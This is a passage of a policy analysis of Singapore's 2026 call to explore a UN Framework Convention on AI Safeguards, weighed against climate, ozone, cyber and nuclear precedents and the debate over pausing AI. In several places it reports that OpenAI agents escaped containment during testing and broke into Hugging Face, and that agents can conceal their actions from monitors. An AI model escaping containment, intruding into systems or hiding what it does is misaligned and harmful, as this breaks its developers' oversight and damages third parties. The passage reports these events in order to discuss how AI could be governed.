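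Singapore neither accepted nor declined the invitation. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development, told parliament in September that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either group, and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Five ASEAN members, including Indonesia and Malaysia, had signed at WAICO's founding. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought joining could give Singapore more say over standards if the organisation proved substantial and independent, according to Sun Media's Chinese-language report *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Other analysts warned of American technology sanctions.

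| Arrangement | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to it | Open to it | Open to it |
| US-China incident channel | Party | Party | Outside |
| Finland-Norway declaration | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory | Signed |
| WAICO | Outside | Proposed it | Invited; undecided in September |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | Outside | Member |

### Rules without the leading powers

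If the United States stays out, rules that everyone else accepts may not bind anyone who matters. Balakrishnan's reply, put together from several remarks, is that the UN is "the only game in town", that great powers still come to it and sometimes agree, and that countries have to start somewhere. This is a good reason to keep talking, but it leaves open how to get a reluctant superpower to accept limits.

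Other countries have some leverage over companies. A government can refuse to let a firm sell a model that has not passed certain tests, and few firms would want to lose the markets of Germany, Canada and the declaration's other signatories all at once. Some companies may even welcome common rules. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms asked the UN in September to set controls on the technology, although asking for controls in general is easier than accepting one that costs them money.

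Sales rules would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, however, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Only a government with authority over the developer can impose safety rules at that stage and send inspectors to check. The objection is therefore largely right about loss of control, the danger Balakrishnan now lists first, because an agreement without the United States and China would not cover the places where the most capable systems are first run. It applies less to his plans for testing products before local use, sharing incident reports and training officials, which other countries can begin without those two.

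### Singapore's own interest

At the 2023 development event, Balakrishnan admitted that his views were "quite naturally biased" towards openness. He told the audience to look up a map of Asia's submarine cables and see how many run into Singapore. He said the country could not compete with Silicon Valley but could be a "vital node" that Silicon Valley needs. At the Asia Society three years later, he said the priorities for Singapore and its neighbours were access to technology, open supply chains and using AI across their economies.

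His position closely fits these interests. He argues against both a halt to AI development and a split between American and Chinese technology, either of which would hurt Singapore because it imports its most advanced AI. Common standards would save its companies from satisfying two sets of rules, a problem Teo also raised when discussing WAICO. Singapore's caution about choosing between the Chinese and American groups makes sense for the same reason.

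Balakrishnan's argument can serve Singapore's interests and still be right, and plenty of other states would gain from common standards. But small states do not all want the same things, and Singapore is one of the richest and best connected of them. A poor island with few people online may care more about money for networks and computing power than about whether its companies can work with both American and Chinese systems.

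## From a call for dialogue to a proposed UN convention

Balakrishnan called for a dialogue on AI in 2023. By the time he suggested a treaty in 2026, governments had largely met his first request by setting up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the UN.

### The requests from 2023 to 2025

The 2023 request was mostly about war. Balakrishnan called for an inclusive dialogue and asked states to "urgently consider oversight" of AI systems used in conflict and to take precautions against miscalculation. He did not say who should oversee these systems. He was optimistic that the UN could establish norms, or voluntary standards of conduct for states, but did not suggest a treaty on AI.

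At the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, Balakrishnan said that digital technologies needed "common rules" to bring out their benefits and reduce their risks (*Statement by Minister (FA) Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2024). He also mentioned the AI Playbook for Small States, a guide that Singapore had launched with Rwanda. In the general debate five days later, he called for guardrails to protect "human safety, human dignity and values", and promised to work with other members on the Advisory Body's recommendations.

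Those recommendations were fairly modest. The Advisory Body wanted an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a fund and a training network for poorer countries. It did not recommend an international AI agency, though it said governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

The Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel may summarise evidence useful for policy but may not tell governments what to do. Some governments watch that limit closely. In June 2026, India's ambassador told the panel's co-chairs that its work must stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*).

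The UN's secretary-general launched the Dialogue in September 2025 as part of a system with three pillars: policy, science and capacity (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was pleased that it would bring in a wide range of participants and expertise (Teo, *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2025).

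Balakrishnan mentioned neither body in his general debate speech that week. He asked for "early, constructive and inclusive" engagement on AI (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's National Statement*, 2025). He had used almost the same words at the Security Council two days earlier, where he also asked the Council and the Assembly to build on existing work on military AI in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security. The general debate request was the vaguest of his four yearly requests, perhaps because the Dialogue had only just launched and there was little new to ask for.

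### The first Global Dialogue

The panel's 40 experts convened in February 2026 and published their first findings a week before governments met in Geneva for the Dialogue, The Stack reported. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI. The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In the consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to IT-Online.

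In July Guterres also asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and managing risk. He said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). Singapore's contribution in Geneva focused on putting AI to use. Teo (2026) said in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention* that a country first needs reliable infrastructure, good data and people with the right skills. That emphasis was natural in a session on AI's benefits, but it makes Balakrishnan's proposal less than three months later look like a considerable step.

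Balakrishnan did not explain why he moved from calling for dialogue to proposing a convention. The most likely reason is that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that same July, and the UN's two new bodies could only study and discuss such events.

### Lessons from cyberspace and the oceans

Balakrishnan has regularly cited two negotiations chaired by Singaporeans as evidence that the UN can still make rules. The first is the OEWG on cyberspace. In September 2025 he stressed that it had reached consensus among the major powers (Asia News Network, *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*). That October, Brandon Lim asked delegations in the First Committee to support Singapore's resolution by consensus too, and looked forward to the work of the new Global Mechanism (Lim, 2025, *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary*).

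The General Assembly had first taken up the subject in 1998, after a Russian proposal. By 2015, a group of government experts had agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The OEWG built on those norms and gave the discussion a permanent forum.

Deciding by consensus might also keep the United States, Russia and China in talks on AI, but the content of the cyber norms is less useful for AI. A government can keep a promise not to attack another country's hospitals by controlling its own officials, but no official ordered the attack on Hugging Face. To keep a promise that no AI agent will escape from a test, a government has to regulate companies, and the cyber norms give little guidance on how to do that. The norms are also voluntary, and states kept hacking each other while discussing them.

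The treaty on marine life beyond national waters is legally binding, which makes it a closer precedent for a convention. In 2023 Balakrishnan asked governments to bring the "same constructive spirit" to other parts of the "global commons", in which he included AI. But nobody owns a commons, such as the high seas. Companies own frontier models and run them in data centres on some country's territory, so that country can say its own laws are enough. AI's dangers are still shared, which may be what he meant.

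The marine negotiators could also build on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out where national waters end. Negotiators of an AI treaty would first have to agree on what they were regulating, including which models count as frontier AI and what counts as losing control of one.

### What he proposed in 2026

Balakrishnan told the Assembly that every option should be considered, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", Garekar reported. This is much weaker than formally proposing a treaty, which would mean circulating a text or at least a resolution to open negotiations. He said states should be prepared to create new institutions "if necessary", and that they "may" need one for technical standards. At the Asia Society the day before, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" (IANS).

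The caution makes sense for Singapore. By raising an idea, Singapore can find out who is interested. Sponsoring a text four days after Trump rejected global control of AI would have meant a public dispute with an important partner.

He was firmer about what the safeguards should do. He wanted rigorous testing and evaluation before deployment, "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do", and ways to intervene when they behave badly. He also said that human beings must ultimately remain in charge.

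Each of these needs much more detail. Testing before deployment would catch a model that helps people make weapons, but the OpenAI agents escaped during testing, so a convention would also need rules on how companies contain a model while they test it. Limits on autonomous systems could range from a ban on launching nuclear weapons to a spending cap on a shopping agent. The call for ways to intervene is also slightly at odds with his remark the day before that nobody has absolute control of the kill switch. The two are compatible if he wants a switch that works most of the time, with other precautions for when it fails.

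In the passages Garekar quotes, Balakrishnan did not say who would run the tests, or whether a government would have to block a model that failed. Those points would be the hardest to negotiate in a convention.

### How a framework convention works

A framework convention lets states begin before they agree on the difficult parts. They first negotiate a treaty with a goal, some principles and a few general duties, such as reporting on what they are doing. The treaty also sets up regular meetings of its members and a small staff. It takes effect once enough states have ratified it, or formally agreed to be bound. The members can then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with more specific obligations. A state can join the convention without joining its protocols.

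The climate convention, which Garekar gave as an example, shows that governments can agree on a UN convention quickly but take much longer to bring binding targets into force. The General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, and more than 150 governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It entered into force in March 1994 but did not bind any country to a specific cut in emissions. The first binding targets came in the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997. It entered into force in February 2005, nearly 13 years after the signing in Rio.

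| Agreement | Text adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1982 | 1994 |
| Ozone convention (Vienna) | 1985 | 1988 |
| First ozone protocol (Montreal) | 1987 | 1989 |
| Climate convention | 1992 | 1994 |
| First climate protocol (Kyoto) | 1997 | 2005 |
| Marine life beyond national waters | 2023 | 2026 |

A similar delay with AI would be very harmful. In September 2023, Balakrishnan spoke of agents as the next stage of the technology, and less than three years later agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

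The ozone agreements are more encouraging. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals only two and a half years later. A few companies made most of those chemicals, just as a few now make frontier AI. But manufacturers could develop substitutes, and the United States, home to the largest producer, pushed for the limits. An AI convention would currently have neither advantage.

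Much would also depend on the threshold states set for entry into force. Kyoto needed 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect until Russia did. If an AI protocol counted only the number of states, small countries could bring it into force by themselves, possibly without binding anyone who builds frontier models. If it also required a share of the world's computing power, it would cover the countries where those models are built, but the United States could probably block it.

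Even without a protocol, a convention could do some good early on. Its members would have to meet and report, and they would have an organisation in place if a serious accident suddenly made governments willing to accept limits.

### Telecommunications and nuclear models

Balakrishnan gave two examples of bodies whose functions an AI institution might copy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites.

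Phone companies largely follow telecommunications standards without being forced to, because a company that ignores them cannot connect its customers to anyone else's. AI developers often have an incentive to ignore safety standards, because a developer that skips a month of testing can release its model a month earlier, and other people may suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong. The ITU is therefore a good model for agreeing on how to label AI-generated images or how agents should identify themselves, but a poor one for making a company hold back a dangerous product.

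The IAEA has the stronger powers, and people who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have its inspectors in mind. In the sentence Garekar quotes, Balakrishnan spoke only of "setting common technical standards", though he may want inspections too.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of looking for something physical. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and the IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Inspectors measure the material a country holds and compare it with the country's records. They can also wipe surfaces inside a plant to find traces of material the government never declared.

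An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell whether there are others. Inspectors would have to test a model to learn what it can do, and the UN panel has warned that agents can conceal what they are doing. The chips and power supply are easier to check, since training a frontier model takes very large data centres. Inspectors could therefore probably establish where a country is able to train such models, and with enough access to a developer's records they might learn what it had trained. They would have much more trouble showing that a model is safe or that nobody has moved it.

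The nuclear system also has a political weakness. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for, and the United States and China might insist on the same for AI.

### Whether it is too late for a halt

Balakrishnan rejected a halt to AI development in the same speech. He said that "the genie is already out of the bottle" and that it is too late to stop because of superpower rivalry and the "huge financial incentives" of companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society, he estimated the American lead over China in such models at perhaps six months, which helps explain why neither side would want to stop first.

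He compared safe AI to a fast car, which needs a powerful engine and good brakes and, once it leaves its own neighbourhood, shared rules, traffic lights, insurance, norms of behaviour and seat belts. The comparison is a good answer to people who think every rule is an obstacle, but it assumes that somebody knows how to build the brakes. Nobody yet has a way to stop a capable AI agent that is as reliable as a car's brakes, as he had said himself the day before. The comparison also supports an agreement to stop under certain conditions, as cars do at a red light, at least as well as it supports his case against a halt.

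His two reasons are also a problem for his own proposal. If rivalry and money make a pause impossible, they will also make governments and companies resist any test that could delay a model by six months. He could reply that safeguards are much less of a burden than a halt, so rivals can accept them more easily. This is probably true of incident reports and basic security, but less clearly true of rules strict enough to keep a valuable model off the market.

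People who want a pause generally ask for something narrower than a stop to all AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The companies did not pause, which supports Balakrishnan's view of their incentives. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Governments could still restrict models that nobody has built, even though it may be too late to withdraw existing ones.

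Guterres left more room for slowing AI than Balakrishnan did. On 16 September he said that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, and that slowing AI when the risks became too great would take "more than good intentions" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Six days later, in the general debate, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, according to Moyo.

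Two months after the speech, OpenAI, one of the companies with those financial incentives, proposed limits on AI. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

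Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That method could make a model better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text.

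The exchange weakens Balakrishnan's claim that money rules out any stop, because two leading companies were openly discussing when to hold back. It also shows that they were far from an enforceable agreement. The parties have to agree on what to measure before an inspector can check a limit, and a deal among American companies would still leave out their Chinese competitors.

### Support for common rules

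The best-known calls for similar measures came before Balakrishnan's speech, so they were not responses to it. On 22 September Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, said that a common international legal framework for AI was long overdue, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026). He wanted to speed up work on an international AI convention, a firmer request than Balakrishnan's suggestion to explore one.

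The risk management framework Guterres proposed overlaps with the convention, since both would involve common safeguards. Guterres also asked for independent oversight, which Balakrishnan did not explicitly do. Governments could adopt a framework like Guterres's without making it a treaty. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that not regulating AI and the big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission", Xinhua reported. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". All four wanted more public control, but they would have to choose between quite different plans to agree on a convention.

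Singapore also pursued a smaller project, the incident-reporting pilot that Wong proposed in October. In his 2026 speech, Balakrishnan said that countries should widen participation in regional trade agreements over time and eventually bring them into the multilateral system, according to AsiaOne. The incident-reporting scheme could spread in the same way and become a step towards a convention.
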